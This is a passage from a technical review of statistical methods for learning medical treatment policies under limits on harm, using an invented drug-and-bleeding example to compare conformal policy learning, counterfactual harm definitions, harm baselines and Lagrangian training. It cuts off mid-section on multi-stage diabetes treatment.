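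Knowing how the drug causes harm can help even more. It causes serious bleeding in 5% of the invented patients. If bleeding is the only way it can kill, it kills at most 5% of those who take it, and treating the whole high-risk group uses only half the limit. Survival rates can't rule out other fatal effects, so the hospital would need other good grounds for doing so.

### Conformal policy learning

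Jin and Egami developed conformal policy learning to keep the harm rate below a limit α without needing an accurate model of survival. It builds on conformal inference, a family of methods that evaluate a new case by ranking it against past ones. The simplest version uses data from a trial in which a random half of the patients received the treatment.

The method starts from the hypothesis that treatment would harm the new patient, and treats only if there is enough evidence against it. It has five steps:

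1. Set aside part of the trial data to estimate survival with and without treatment for each kind of patient. Keep the rest for calibration, which means checking the new patient against people whose outcomes are known.
2. Give each calibration patient a proxy label. A treated patient who survived was clearly not killed by the drug, and an untreated patient who died was not someone whom only the drug would have killed. Flag everyone else as possibly harmed: the treated who died and the untreated who survived.
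3. For each kind of patient, keep only the trial arm expected to produce fewer flags. In the invented high-risk group, 25% of treated patients die and 60% of untreated patients survive, so the method keeps the treated ones. Jin and Egami call this selective calibration. If the survival estimates are right, the share flagged equals the upper bound on harm.
4. Rank patients by estimated benefit divided by the estimated upper bound on harm, with the best candidates first. The new patient's p-value is

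 p = (1 + number of flagged calibration patients ranked at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration patients).

5. Treat if p is at or below α and the estimated benefit is positive.

With 999 calibration patients and a limit of 2%, for example, the method treats a new patient only if at most 19 flagged patients rank as high or higher. With fewer than 49 calibration patients, p always exceeds 0.02, so the method treats nobody. Ties can also prevent treatment. If the ranking used only the three invented risk groups, all high-risk patients would tie, about 50 of the 999 calibration patients would be both flagged and in that group, and p would be about 0.05. The method would then treat nobody unless it broke ties at random. A ranking based on many characteristics produces few ties.

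The probability of treating a new patient whom the treatment would harm is guaranteed to be at most α. This holds for trials of any size, provided the new patient comes from the same population, because a new patient is equally likely to have any rank among similar patients. If the labels identified exactly the patients whom treatment would harm, the chance of treating such a patient by mistake would be at most α. The proxy labels flag all of these patients and some others, which can only raise p and make treatment less likely, so the bound still holds. It also holds if the survival estimates are poor, although poor estimates reduce the policy's benefit.

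The limit is a share of all patients, so in the hypothetical population of 1,000, a 2% limit would permit 20 deaths among only 80 treated patients.

With patient records instead of trial data, the guarantee holds only approximately and in large samples. It requires the records to contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, and the developer to have correctly modelled either the clinicians' treatment choices or the outcomes. In simulations with a 5% limit, the harm rate could moderately exceed the limit when both models were wrong.

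Treating patients at random with probability α would also satisfy the constraint, so Jin and Egami report the probability of treatment and the average outcome, which they call welfare, alongside the harm rate. They simulated trials of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 people with a 10% limit on harm, repeated each simulation 200 times, and made harm as common as the outcome rates allowed. Conformal policy learning kept the harm rate close to 10%, with treatment rates and welfare near the best achievable. Three other methods far exceeded the limit. Two of these were at a disadvantage, because one ignores harm by design and the other assumes that outcomes with and without treatment don't move in opposite directions, an assumption the simulation violated.

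The applied study used data from a non-medical experiment in which an AI chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards, and the limit on the harm rate was 2.5%.

| Policy | People treated, out of 667 | Estimated harm rate | Estimated share with the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
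| Conformal, aiming for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The harm rates for the last three policies are uncertain by about one percentage point, so the study doesn't firmly separate them.

The two conformal versions perform similarly here, but they might not in other settings. To treat as many patients as possible, the method starts with those who have the lowest worst-case harm and ignores benefit. In the invented population, with ties broken at random and a limit of 20 per 1,000, this would mean treating all 500 low-risk patients and about 75 at middle risk, preventing about 6 deaths. Ranking patients by benefit relative to harm would mean treating only 80 and preventing 12 deaths.

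### The price of a lower harm rate

Wu and colleagues also maximise value under a limit on the harm rate, and their solution shows what such a limit implies. The best policy treats patients of kind X only if

share saved > (1 + β) × share killed,

where β, the risk-aversion factor, rises as the limit gets stricter. In the invented example with the worst-case figures, the limit of 20 per 1,000 corresponds to a β of 0.6. The drug has to save at least 1.6 patients for each one it kills. The high-risk group just meets this standard, at 40% saved and 25% killed, while the middle-risk group narrowly misses it, at 15% and 10%. A hospital that sets the limit has chosen this exchange rate, perhaps without realising it.

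Wu and colleagues offer several ways to avoid always assuming the worst. One is to treat a patient's outcomes with and without the drug as statistically unrelated, once the recorded characteristics are taken into account. Another is to ask experts for the lowest plausible correlation ρ between them. The harm rate is then at most

μ(0, X)(1 − μ(1, X)) − ρ √[ μ(0, X)(1 − μ(0, X)) μ(1, X)(1 − μ(1, X)) ],

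or the earlier upper bound if that is lower, and never below zero. A positive correlation is often plausible because frail patients tend to do badly either way. The assumption matters a great deal in the invented high-risk group:

| Assumption | Largest share the drug could kill | High-risk patients the limit allows | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 80 | 12 |
| Correlation of at least 0 | 15% | 133 | 20 |
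| Correlation of at least 0.1 | 12.9% | 155 | 23 |
| Correlation of at least 0.24 | 9.9% | 200 | 30 |

No trial comparing this drug with no treatment could show which row is right. When Wu and colleagues simulated an expert who assumed the correlation was at least 0.1 although it was actually zero, the harm rate slightly exceeded the limit.

They also propose capping the upper bound at, say, its 90th percentile across patients. This allows more treatment because it understates the possible harm to the patients who could be harmed most.

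In the same simulations, a limit of 5% reduced the harm rate from 15% to 5% and the share of good outcomes from 56% to 52%. Wu and colleagues call this a minor trade-off. If a good outcome meant survival, though, 40 more patients in every 1,000 would die, because the additional deaths from illness would outnumber the deaths from treatment that the limit prevented.

They then applied the methods to the records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 38% of whom had received right heart catheterisation, a procedure for measuring pressures inside the heart. A policy that maximised estimated 30-day survival and ignored harm would have used the procedure in 75% of patients. With a 5% limit, the worst-case method used it about as often as the clinicians had, but in different patients, with higher estimated survival and a lower estimated harm rate. With a 2% limit, it used the procedure much less often.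 Wu and colleagues used the same survival estimates to select patients and to score the results, which favours the learned policies over the clinicians. They warn that a badly chosen limit can produce a policy that never treats.

For repeated decisions, Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome at each step:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate relative to a reference action.

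Li and colleagues estimate the harm rate from the records, adjust the outcomes, and train a policy on the adjusted outcomes by a standard method. They show that this is equivalent to maximising the outcome while keeping harm within a suitable limit. Estimating the harm rate requires assuming a correlation between outcomes under different actions, and they recommend trying a range of values for it.

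They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of data and four possible drug combinations. These are the results with an assumed correlation of zero:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment pattern in the data | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Learned, β = 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
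| Learned, β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

A β of 5 reduced the harm rate by about 70% and the outcome by about 16%. Li and colleagues describe the outcomes as comparable, which understates the difference. They repeated the analysis with correlations of 0.5 and 1. The harm rate they reported for the policy that ignores harm stayed at 26.8% throughout, even though it depends on the correlation in their formula. They therefore seem to have varied the correlation when training the policy but not when measuring its harm.

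Their definition also compares outcomes one step at a time, so chemotherapy that makes a patient ill this month but prevents a relapse next year would count as harm this month. If no treatment were the reference action, the penalty would discourage starting chemotherapy, although the later benefit would still count in the total.

### Harm compared with what?

Measuring a harm rate requires a baseline to compare treatment with. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) makes this point about policy in general, and adds that requiring an intervention to harm nobody is often unrealistic. In medicine, the main possible baselines are no treatment, usual care, and whichever option would be best for the patient.

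Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, leave the choice open. Their definition takes a default action as an input, and the default need not be to do nothing. If the default is an effective treatment, withholding it counts as harm. For the invented high-risk group, the choice changes the verdict completely:

| Compared with | Patients harmed by treating no one | Patients harmed by treating all 200 |
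|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 to 50 |
| Usual care, if that means treating all 200 | 30 to 80 | 0 |
| The better option for each patient | 30 to 80 | 0 to 50 |

With a limit of 20, the no-treatment policy passes the comparison with no treatment but fails the other two, even at the low end of the range.

Usual care is a natural baseline for measuring harm when a learned policy would replace existing practice, but the comparison misses any harm the two have in common. The clinicians in the records that Festor and colleagues studied often left very low blood pressure untreated, so a policy that did the same would be judged harmless by comparison.

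Of the comparisons in the table, only the one with the better option for each patient counts both kinds of mistake. Both harm figures in its row rise equally with the number of patients the drug kills. If the drug kills nobody, treating no one harms 30 patients and treating everyone harms none. If it kills 50, treating no one harms 80 and treating everyone harms 50. The difference is always 30, the net number of deaths that treating the group prevents. Ranking policies by this kind of harm therefore gives the same order as ranking them by deaths, and a trial can establish that order without identifying the patients the drug would kill.

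When more than two treatments are compared in pairs, the rankings can form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
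| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 are cured with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 are cured without side effects, 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis |

The outcomes, ranked from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent infection, cure with side effects and cure without side effects. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that approved each change because it helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore end up with a treatment that leaves most patients worse off than no treatment. Comparing every change with the same baseline avoids this problem, but a hospital that updates "usual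 care" after every change has no fixed baseline.

### Whether causing a death is worse than allowing one

The case for a separate limit on harm caused by treatment is that averages can hide such harm. Kallus argues that a change with an average effect of zero can't be called harmless if it makes a sizable group worse off. Jin and Egami give the example of an intervention that helps 60% of people and harms 40% by the same amount. It is beneficial on average, but a decision-maker might still refuse to impose it on everyone. They also argue that people can trust an automated system only if its developers control how often it harms the people selected for treatment.

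In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) interpret "do no harm" to mean that killing a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than failing to treat a patient whom the treatment would have saved.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question that reading. Withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to someone it would save. They see no obvious reason to value the two differently, unless treating counts as "doing" something and withholding does not. They also argue that modern medical ethics judges doctors by a standard of due care. If two treatments have equal average results but each would kill some patients whom the other would save, a doctor who chooses either one meets that standard, even if it harms the particular patient.

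Under their alternative definition, interventionist harm, a treatment is harmful if patients with the same relevant characteristics have worse outcomes on average with it than without it. By this definition, the drug doesn't harm the hypothetical high-risk group, because 75% survive with it and 60% without it. A trial can measure both survival rates.

Giving extra weight to deaths caused by treatment, by contrast, can make the decision depend on how many patients the drug kills and how many it saves, which a trial can't measure separately. Suppose a doctor counts a death caused by the drug as twice as bad as a death from withholding it. If the drug kills 10% of high-risk patients and saves 25%, the doctor should treat them. If it kills 20% and saves 35%, the doctor should not. In both cases, survival is 60% without the drug and 75% with it, so the doctor can't use the trial results to choose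 between treating and not treating.

Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most a decision could lose compared with the best choice. At a weight of two, treating the group loses 0.10 per patient, measured in deaths from withholding, if the drug turns out to kill 25%. Withholding the drug loses 0.15 if it would have killed nobody, so the rule still selects treatment. At weights above 2.2 it selects withholding, and 30 more of the 200 patients can be expected to die.

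The two approaches don't always conflict. After the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defended counterfactual reasoning about harm, Sarvet and Stensrud argued in their 2024 *Rejoinder* that people who accept such reasoning and people who reject it will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The approaches conflict when someone gives extra weight to deaths caused by treatment, because the policy with the best weighted score may then lead to more total deaths than another available policy.

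The simplest way to keep a policy from drifting towards withholding treatment is to reverse the problem and minimise the harm rate while keeping value above a stated minimum. Wu and colleagues mention this option for highly risk-averse settings. If the invented hospital required at least 30 prevented deaths and assumed the upper bound on harm, it would treat exactly the 200 high-risk patients. It would have to acknowledge that the drug might kill as many as 50 of them.

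## Choosing how strict the limit should be

The hospital in the invented example set a limit of 20 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients without first working out what other limits would achieve. The drug causes bleeding in 5% of those who take it, whatever their risk group, so the best policy under any limit treats the high-risk group first, then the middle group, then the low-risk group.

| Limit (bleeds per 1,000) | Whom the best policy treats | Deaths prevented | Extra deaths prevented per extra bleed since the row above |
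|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 0 | |
| 10 | 200 high-risk | 30 | 3 |
| 20 | 200 high-risk, 200 middle-risk | 40 | 1 |
| 25 | 200 high-risk, 300 middle-risk | 45 | 1 |
| 50 | Everyone | 47.5 | 0.1 |

Raising the limit from 20 to 25 would prevent five more deaths, but raising it from 25 to 50 would prevent only 2.5 more and cause 25 more bleeds.

### The exchange rate behind a limit

The last column is a marginal exchange rate: the number of deaths that one more permitted bleed would prevent. Mathematicians call it the Lagrange multiplier, λ. To see where it comes from, suppose the hospital drops the limit and instead counts each bleed as equivalent to λ deaths. It then treats patients of kind X whenever

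Δμ(X) > λ · Δν(X),

where Δμ(X) is the drug's effect on their chance of survival and Δν(X), as before, its effect on their risk of bleeding. If λ is 2, the high-risk group qualifies, because 15 percentage points of survival exceed twice 5 points of bleeding, and the middle group doesn't. The result is 10 bleeds, exactly as under a limit of 10. If λ is 1, the middle group breaks even, so treating any number of them is equally good. That is why the multiplier is 1 at every limit between 10 and 25. At limits above 50 it is zero, because the hospital already treats everyone.

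*Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints* (Qiu, Carone and Luedtke, 2022) proves the general version for a limited treatment budget. The best policy ranks patients by expected benefit per unit of expected cost and treats from the top until it reaches the limit. If the limit allows treating only some of a group with equal ratios, the policy treats each member with the same probability. Under the limit of 20 bleeds, each middle-risk patient would have a two-thirds chance of getting the drug. A hospital that doesn't want to assign treatment by chance has a reason to choose a limit of 10 or 25 instead.

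*Everywhere Learning* (2026) notes that in constrained learning generally, a large multiplier means the result is highly sensitive to the constraint. In the invented population, small changes to the limit matter most below 10 bleeds, where lowering it by one bleed results in three more deaths.

The hospital could also choose the exchange rate first and derive the limit from it. Wu and colleagues suggest this for limits on the counterfactual harm rate. They propose trying a range of weights for benefit and harm and calculating the limit each pair implies, to avoid limits so strict that the policy treats nobody or so loose that they change nothing. In the invented population, the implied limit is 25 if a bleed counts as half a death and 10 if it counts as two deaths.

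The hospital's limit of 20 is hard to defend because it gives a bleed the same weight as a death, even though the death figures already include fatal bleeds. Unless most survivors of a bleed are left severely disabled, 25 would be a better choice.

### Small samples make a limit stricter

Developers have to estimate both benefit and harm, and a cautious method allows for error in both estimates. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues split their data into three parts. They use two to train candidate policies (50 in their simulations) with different constraint weights and degrees of smoothing. They use the third to calculate a 95% upper confidence bound on each candidate's adverse events and a 95% lower bound on its value. They discard every candidate whose upper bound exceeds the limit, then pick the remaining candidate with the highest lower bound on value.

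Using the upper bound protects patients from a policy that looked safe by luck, but it makes the limit stricter in practice than the stated one. Suppose the third part comes from a trial that gave the drug to a random half of 300 people from the invented population. About 30 high-risk patients would take it, and one or two of them would bleed. Treating the high-risk group actually causes 10 bleeds per 1,000, but by a simple approximation the upper bound would be about 23, so the policy would fail a limit of 20. With 1,000 people in the third part, the bound would fall to about 17 and the policy would pass. The no-treatment policy would pass with any sample size.

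The bounds also don't fully prevent an unsafe policy from passing by chance. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues don't adjust for testing many candidates, so this becomes more likely as a developer tries more policies.

### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, recommend choosing the limit, typically 5 to 10%, when designing the study and then keeping it fixed. They apply it through the Neyman-Pearson rule, named after the statisticians whose theory of testing caps one kind of error and then minimises the other.

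Their policy estimates each patient's benefit and treats everyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold t. A separate number, the clinical margin δ, states how much benefit makes treatment worthwhile once its toxicity and burden are taken into account. "Harm" here means treating a patient whose true expected benefit is δ or less, so it includes treating someone who gains a little. For each threshold, Xi and colleagues calculate

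- the harm rate, the share of treated patients whose benefit is δ or less;
- benefit capture, the share of all patients whom the policy treats and whose benefit exceeds δ.

The rule discards every threshold with a harm rate above the tolerance and chooses the remaining one with the highest benefit capture.

Those definitions come from the tutorial's description of the method, but the denominators change elsewhere in it. Xi and colleagues introduce the harm rate as a rate in the whole population, and in their analysis of a real trial they define benefit capture as a share of treated patients. The two rates would then have to add up to 100%, but they report 33% and about 20%. The denominator matters here as much as it does for a limit on bleeding, because a policy with a harm rate of 33% among treated patients could meet a 10% limit on all patients by treating no more than 30% of them.

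Xi and colleagues first tested the rule on simulated trials of 2,000 patients, with a margin of 3 percentage points and a tolerance of 10%. They ran 200 trials in each of three scenarios, in which the treatment's effect on the odds of a good outcome was the same for everyone, varied weakly between patients, or varied strongly. No threshold in any scenario met the requirement that the upper confidence bound on harm be 10% or less. In a representative trial from the scenario with strong variation, the lowest attainable harm rate was 38.9%, and benefit capture was 8.1%.

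The real trial was ACTG 175, which compared HIV drugs. Xi and colleagues used the records of 1,578 patients who received either zidovudine alone or zidovudine with a second drug, and counted patients as doing well if they had no event by 96 weeks. They set the margin at zero. The estimated harm rate stayed at about 32 to 34% whatever the threshold, so again no policy met the 10% limit. Treating nearly everyone with the combination had the highest estimated value.

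Xi and colleagues attribute the failures to the data and the constraint, arguing that no threshold can succeed if too many treated patients don't benefit. But their simulations include a scenario in which nearly everyone benefits.

### Why noisy labels overstate harm

Nobody can observe an individual patient's expected benefit, so Xi and colleagues use a substitute, the doubly robust pseudo-outcome:

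φ = μ(1, X) − μ(0, X) + A(Y − μ(1, X)) / e(X) − (1 − A)(Y − μ(0, X)) / (1 − e(X)).

A is 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 if not, Y is the outcome, μ(1, X) and μ(0, X) are the expected outcomes with and without treatment, and e(X) is the probability of receiving it. The formula starts with the predicted benefit and corrects it using the difference between the patient's actual and predicted outcomes. The average of φ over many similar patients gives their expected benefit. Xi and colleagues, however, label each patient as harmed if that patient's own φ is δ or less.

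The invented high-risk group shows the problem. Survival is 75% with the drug and 60% without it. In a trial that gave the drug to a random half, φ would take four values:

| Patient | φ | Label with a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and survived | 0.65 | Benefit |
| Took the drug and died | −1.35 | Harm |
| Went without and survived | −0.65 | Harm |
| Went without and died | 1.35 | Benefit |

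The average of 0.15 is correct, but the label depends only on whether the patient took the drug and whether they survived. It marks 42.5% of the group as harmed, although by the tutorial's definition nobody is, because every member has the same expected benefit of 15 points. Jin and Egami flag the same patients as possibly harmed, but only to put a cautious upper bound on the counterfactual harm rate.

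With a yes-or-no outcome and equal allocation, the labelled harm rate is always about

(1 − average benefit among treated patients) / 2.

A treatment that does nothing scores 50%. To score 10%, it would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by 80 percentage points, which very few treatments do. The labels would also have hidden the difference between good and bad policies in the invented population:

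| Policy | Treated patients who gain 3 points or less | Labelled harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the high-risk group | 0% | 42.5% |
| Treat the high- and middle-risk groups | 0% | 45.5% |
| Treat everyone | 50% | 47.6% |

In the simulated scenario where treatment has the same effect on everyone's odds, the published settings imply that more than 99% of patients gain more than 3 points. Treating everyone would therefore produce a true harm rate below 1%, but a labelled harm rate of about 45%. In the scenario with strong variation, the labelled harm rate of 38.9% corresponds to an average benefit of about 22 points, or about seven times the 3-point margin.

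The HIV result has a similar explanation. Xi and colleagues' ranking results imply an average benefit of roughly 14 points, and about two-thirds of the patients received the combination. If every patient had gained exactly 14 points, the labels would still have marked between 32 and 35% as harmed, assuming that 80 to 90% did well on the combination. The reported 32 to 34% is therefore not evidence that a third of the patients failed to benefit. Some may have, but the labels can't show how many. A statistical test found that the benefit varied between patients, and those least able to carry out everyday activities appeared to do worse on the combination.

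*Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) describes the same weakness in a related task, judging the accuracy of individual predictions of benefit. If a developer compares each prediction with φ, the expected squared error is the true squared error plus the variance of φ, and the variance can affect the ranking of patients more than the true error does. The paper's method estimates the variance and subtracts it. For harm labels, it is simpler to average φ over groups of patients with similar predicted benefit before comparing it with the margin. In the invented high-risk group, φ has a standard deviation of 0.92 for one patient, but the average over 400 patients has a standard error of 0.05, small enough to distinguish a benefit of 15 points from one of 3.

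### When no active policy meets the limit

Sometimes a sound measure of harm will still rule out every policy that treats anyone. The developer then has four options.

One option is to look for better predictors. For instance, the invented hospital can't treat anyone if bleeding is limited to 2% of treated patients. If a new test showed that half of each risk group had a 2% risk of bleeding and the other half 8%, the hospital could treat the lower-risk half of each group and prevent about 24 deaths. Xi and colleagues likewise suggest using more biomarkers or a different endpoint for the HIV data.

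The developer can also ask for a looser limit. Some training methods relax limits automatically. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies a rising penalty to each step beyond the original limit and relaxes the limit until the penalty for the next step would exceed its benefit. Say the invented hospital starts with a limit of 5 bleeds and counts the first bleed above it as half a death, with each further bleed counting as half a death more than the last. The method would stop at 10 bleeds, because the tenth counts as 2.5 deaths and allows three to be prevented, while the eleventh counts as three and would prevent only one. This is a reasonable way to propose a new limit, but someone with authority should approve it before it takes effect, record the reason and have the policy tested on data not used in the revision.

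A uniform strategy, which gives every eligible patient the same treatment, makes sense if the data can't identify who benefits. Xi and colleagues prefer one for the HIV comparison, but by their labels, giving everyone the combination has a harm rate of about a third. A report that chooses this strategy should state that it overrides the 10% limit.

The last option is not to deploy the policy, which differs from deploying the no-treatment policy because clinicians continue to treat patients as before. If the invented hospital's doctors already treat the high-risk group, 110 patients will die under existing care. Deploying the no-treatment policy would raise that to 140.

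If software silently returns "never treat" when it fails to find an acceptable policy, users can't tell whether the drug doesn't help, no candidate met the limit, or the sample was too small to show that one did. Each calls for a different response: abandoning the drug, reconsidering the limit, or collecting more data. The software should instead report that it found no acceptable policy, along with the closest candidate and the limit that candidate would need.

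In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) test an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm must, with high probability, avoid making dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the current doses. It has a safer fallback, which is to return the current doses instead of a new policy. In 200 simulated trials, it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, whereas a standard algorithm often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues also report how often their algorithm changed the doses, so readers can distinguish safe improvement from inaction. The algorithm could improve on the starting doses with three to six months of data.

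### Who should set the limit

Thomas and colleagues argue that the people who apply an algorithm should define the harm and the acceptable probability of exceeding the limit, while its designers make sure that it complies, because users know their own field but may not know much statistics. In a hospital, these users would usually be clinicians or managers. They can judge how serious a bleed is medically, but patients bear both the bleeds and the deaths, and developers have no special standing to trade one against the other. A sensible arrangement is for a group of clinicians and patients to choose the limit, with developers showing them the benefit at each level.

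The group may need to set several limits. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for conditions such as type 2 diabetes that requires a separate risk limit at each stage of treatment. Separate limits prevent a policy from concentrating all the risk in one stage, but they also prevent it from using one stage's unused risk allowance in another.

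Surveys can show what exchange rates patients would accept. In a discrete-choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between hypothetical treatments with different benefits and risks, and researchers infer how much of one they would give up for the other. In a threshold exercise, which is more direct, the interviewer keeps raising the risk of bleeding until the person no longer wants the drug. Suppose patients in the invented population would typically accept up to two serious bleeds to prevent one death. A bleed then counts as half a death, which implies a limit of 25.

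People give a range of answers in such surveys, and a single limit can't match them all. A middle-risk patient gains 5 points of survival for 5 points of bleeding risk. Most people would probably accept that, but someone who has already survived a serious bleed might not. For middle-risk patients, the policy could present both figures and leave the choice to the patient and doctor.

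## Training the policy so that the constraint does not stop it treating

Once a hospital has chosen a limit, a developer has to find the best policy within it. The invented hospital can do this by hand because it knows the death and bleeding rates of its three risk groups. Real developers have to train a policy on data from thousands of patients, each with many characteristics, and training can produce a policy that treats far fewer patients than the limit allows.

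### The training loop

Many methods use a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ · (C(π) − d).

V(π) is the policy's value, C(π) is its expected cost and d is the limit. The multiplier λ is the exchange rate from the previous section, here the number of deaths that one bleed counts for. Training goes as follows:

1. Estimate the value and cost of the current policy.
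2. Change the policy to increase L, so that each unit of cost carries a penalty of λ.
3. Adjust the multiplier to max{0, λ + η · (C(π) − d)}. It rises if the cost is above the limit and falls if the cost is below it. The step size η sets how fast.
4. Repeat until the policy and the multiplier settle.

Suppose the invented hospital has a limit of 20 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients. The developer starts with a weight of 0.05 deaths per bleed and changes it by 0.02 for each bleed above or below the limit. If every round finds the best policy for the current weight, training looks like this:

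| Round | Deaths that one bleed counts for | Whom the policy treats | Bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Everyone | 50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | High- and middle-risk groups | 25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | High- and middle-risk groups | 25 |
| 4 | 0.85 | High- and middle-risk groups | 25 |
| 5 | 0.95 | High- and middle-risk groups | 25 |
| 6 | 1.05 | High-risk group | 10 |

The weight then drops back to 0.85, and rounds 4 to 6 repeat indefinitely. The policies from these three rounds cause 20 bleeds on average. Picking one of them at random for each patient prevents 40 deaths, which is the best any policy can do under this limit. No single round produces this mixed policy, so a developer who keeps only the last round's policy will either exceed the limit by 5 bleeds or leave half of it unused.

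### How training leaves part of the limit unused

A larger step size makes the stopping point matter more. If the weight changes by 0.2 per bleed instead of 0.02, it jumps from 0.05 to 6.05 after round 1. No group gains enough to justify treatment at that weight, so round 2 treats nobody. The weight then falls to 2.05, round 3 treats the high-risk group, and the cycle starts again. A developer who stops at the first policy within the limit gets the no-treatment policy. Even averaged over the three rounds, treatment prevents only about 26 deaths, with bleeds still at 20.

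A fixed penalty can also permanently stop the policy from treating patients. If each bleed always counts as four deaths, the policy treats nobody, even though the limit allows 400 patients to have the drug. An adjustable multiplier would fall when the policy treated fewer patients than the limit allows.

Overestimating the cost is harder to notice. The drug causes bleeding in 5% of the invented patients who take it, but training might use a higher estimate:

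| Estimated bleeding risk | Patients treated | Bleeds expected in training | Actual bleeds | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

A policy's unused allowance is the limit minus its actual cost. In an exact solution, either the allowance is fully used or the multiplier is zero. So if some allowance is unused and the multiplier is positive, training has missed the best policy. If the multiplier is zero, the unused allowance may not be a problem. For instance, with a limit of 60 bleeds, the invented hospital would treat everyone and leave 10 bleeds of its allowance unused.

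The table also shows why the developer needs a separate estimate of bleeds for this check. The estimate used in training is 20 bleeds in every row, so the developer could not use it to detect an unused allowance.

A policy that uses its full allowance isn't necessarily good either. Treating 400 low-risk patients also causes 20 bleeds but prevents only two deaths.

### Methods for a single decision

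When each patient needs only one decision, a developer can train policies at several fixed weights and choose between them afterwards. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues do this, using the objective

minimise E[ ψ(X)² − 2ψ(X) · Δμ(X) ] + λ · ( E[ π(X) · Δν(X) ] − α ).

Δμ(X) and Δν(X) are the treatment's effects on the outcome and on the risk of the adverse event, and α is the limit. The score ψ(X) runs from −1 to 1. Without the penalty, the best score for each kind of patient equals their expected benefit. The method converts the score into a probability of treatment, π(X), which is 0 for a score of −1 and 1 for a score of 1. Raising λ pushes the scores towards −1.

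The conversion keeps the chance of treatment close to 50% even for patients who would benefit substantially. In its simplest form the probability is (1 + ψ)/2, so a patient with no expected benefit has a 50% chance of treatment, and a high-risk patient in the invented population, who gains 15 percentage points of survival, has a chance of only 57.5%. Meeting the limit of 20 bleeds requires a weight of about 20, which lowers the chances to roughly 45% in the high-risk group, 40% in the middle group and 38% in the low group. The resulting policy reaches the bleed limit but prevents only about 20 deaths, half the number possible.

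Turning the probabilities into yes-or-no recommendations helps. If the hospital treats everyone whose probability is at least 45%, it treats exactly the high-risk group and prevents 30 deaths. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues found in simulations that recommendations often had a higher value than the probabilities behind them while still meeting the constraint. However, the recommendations varied more from run to run.

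Penalty weights that are too small can result in nobody being treated, just as weights that are too large can. The simulations tried weights from 1 to 10. In the invented population, with the simple conversion, even a weight of 10 gives 23 bleeds. Every candidate would exceed the limit, so the method would fall back on recommending that nobody be treated.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that each weight has a single best solution and that their search approaches it, with an error bound roughly inversely proportional to the number of iterations. The proof doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on a finite sample will respect the limit, so they rely on the upper confidence bound described in the previous section for that. They also assume that treatment never makes the adverse event less likely, which excludes events that treatment can correct, such as low urine output.

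They compared their method with BR-O, which Yuanjia Wang, Haoda Fu and Donglin Zeng developed in 2018 for randomised trials. BR-O searches directly for yes-or-no rules and limits the total rate of adverse events rather than the increase over no treatment. In the main comparison, they trained each method on 3,000 simulated patients, allowing adverse events to rise by at most 10 percentage points, and repeated this 50 times. They scored the policies on a million simulated patients for whom they knew the outcomes both with and without treatment.

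BR-O failed to converge in 33 of the 50 runs. Some of its policies had a higher value than those of the newer method but exceeded the limit, and they often resembled the policy that ignores adverse events. In another scenario, BR-O stayed within the limit and outperformed the newer method. The newer method seems more dependable in these simulations, but it doesn't always find the more useful policy. Access to the true treatment probabilities gave BR-O an advantage, but it was not designed for this kind of data.

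### Limits on each stage or on the whole course

Treating many illnesses requires a series of decisions, each of which affects what the patient will need later. A developer can limit the expected harm at each stage or limit the total over the whole course of treatment.

In their 2024 work on benefit-risk dynamic treatment regimens, Liu and colleagues maximise total benefit over all stages while keeping within separate risk limits. They applied the method to a study of type 2 diabetes. Treatment usually begins with metformin, and patients whose blood sugar stays above target may need insulin, which can cause low blood sugar.

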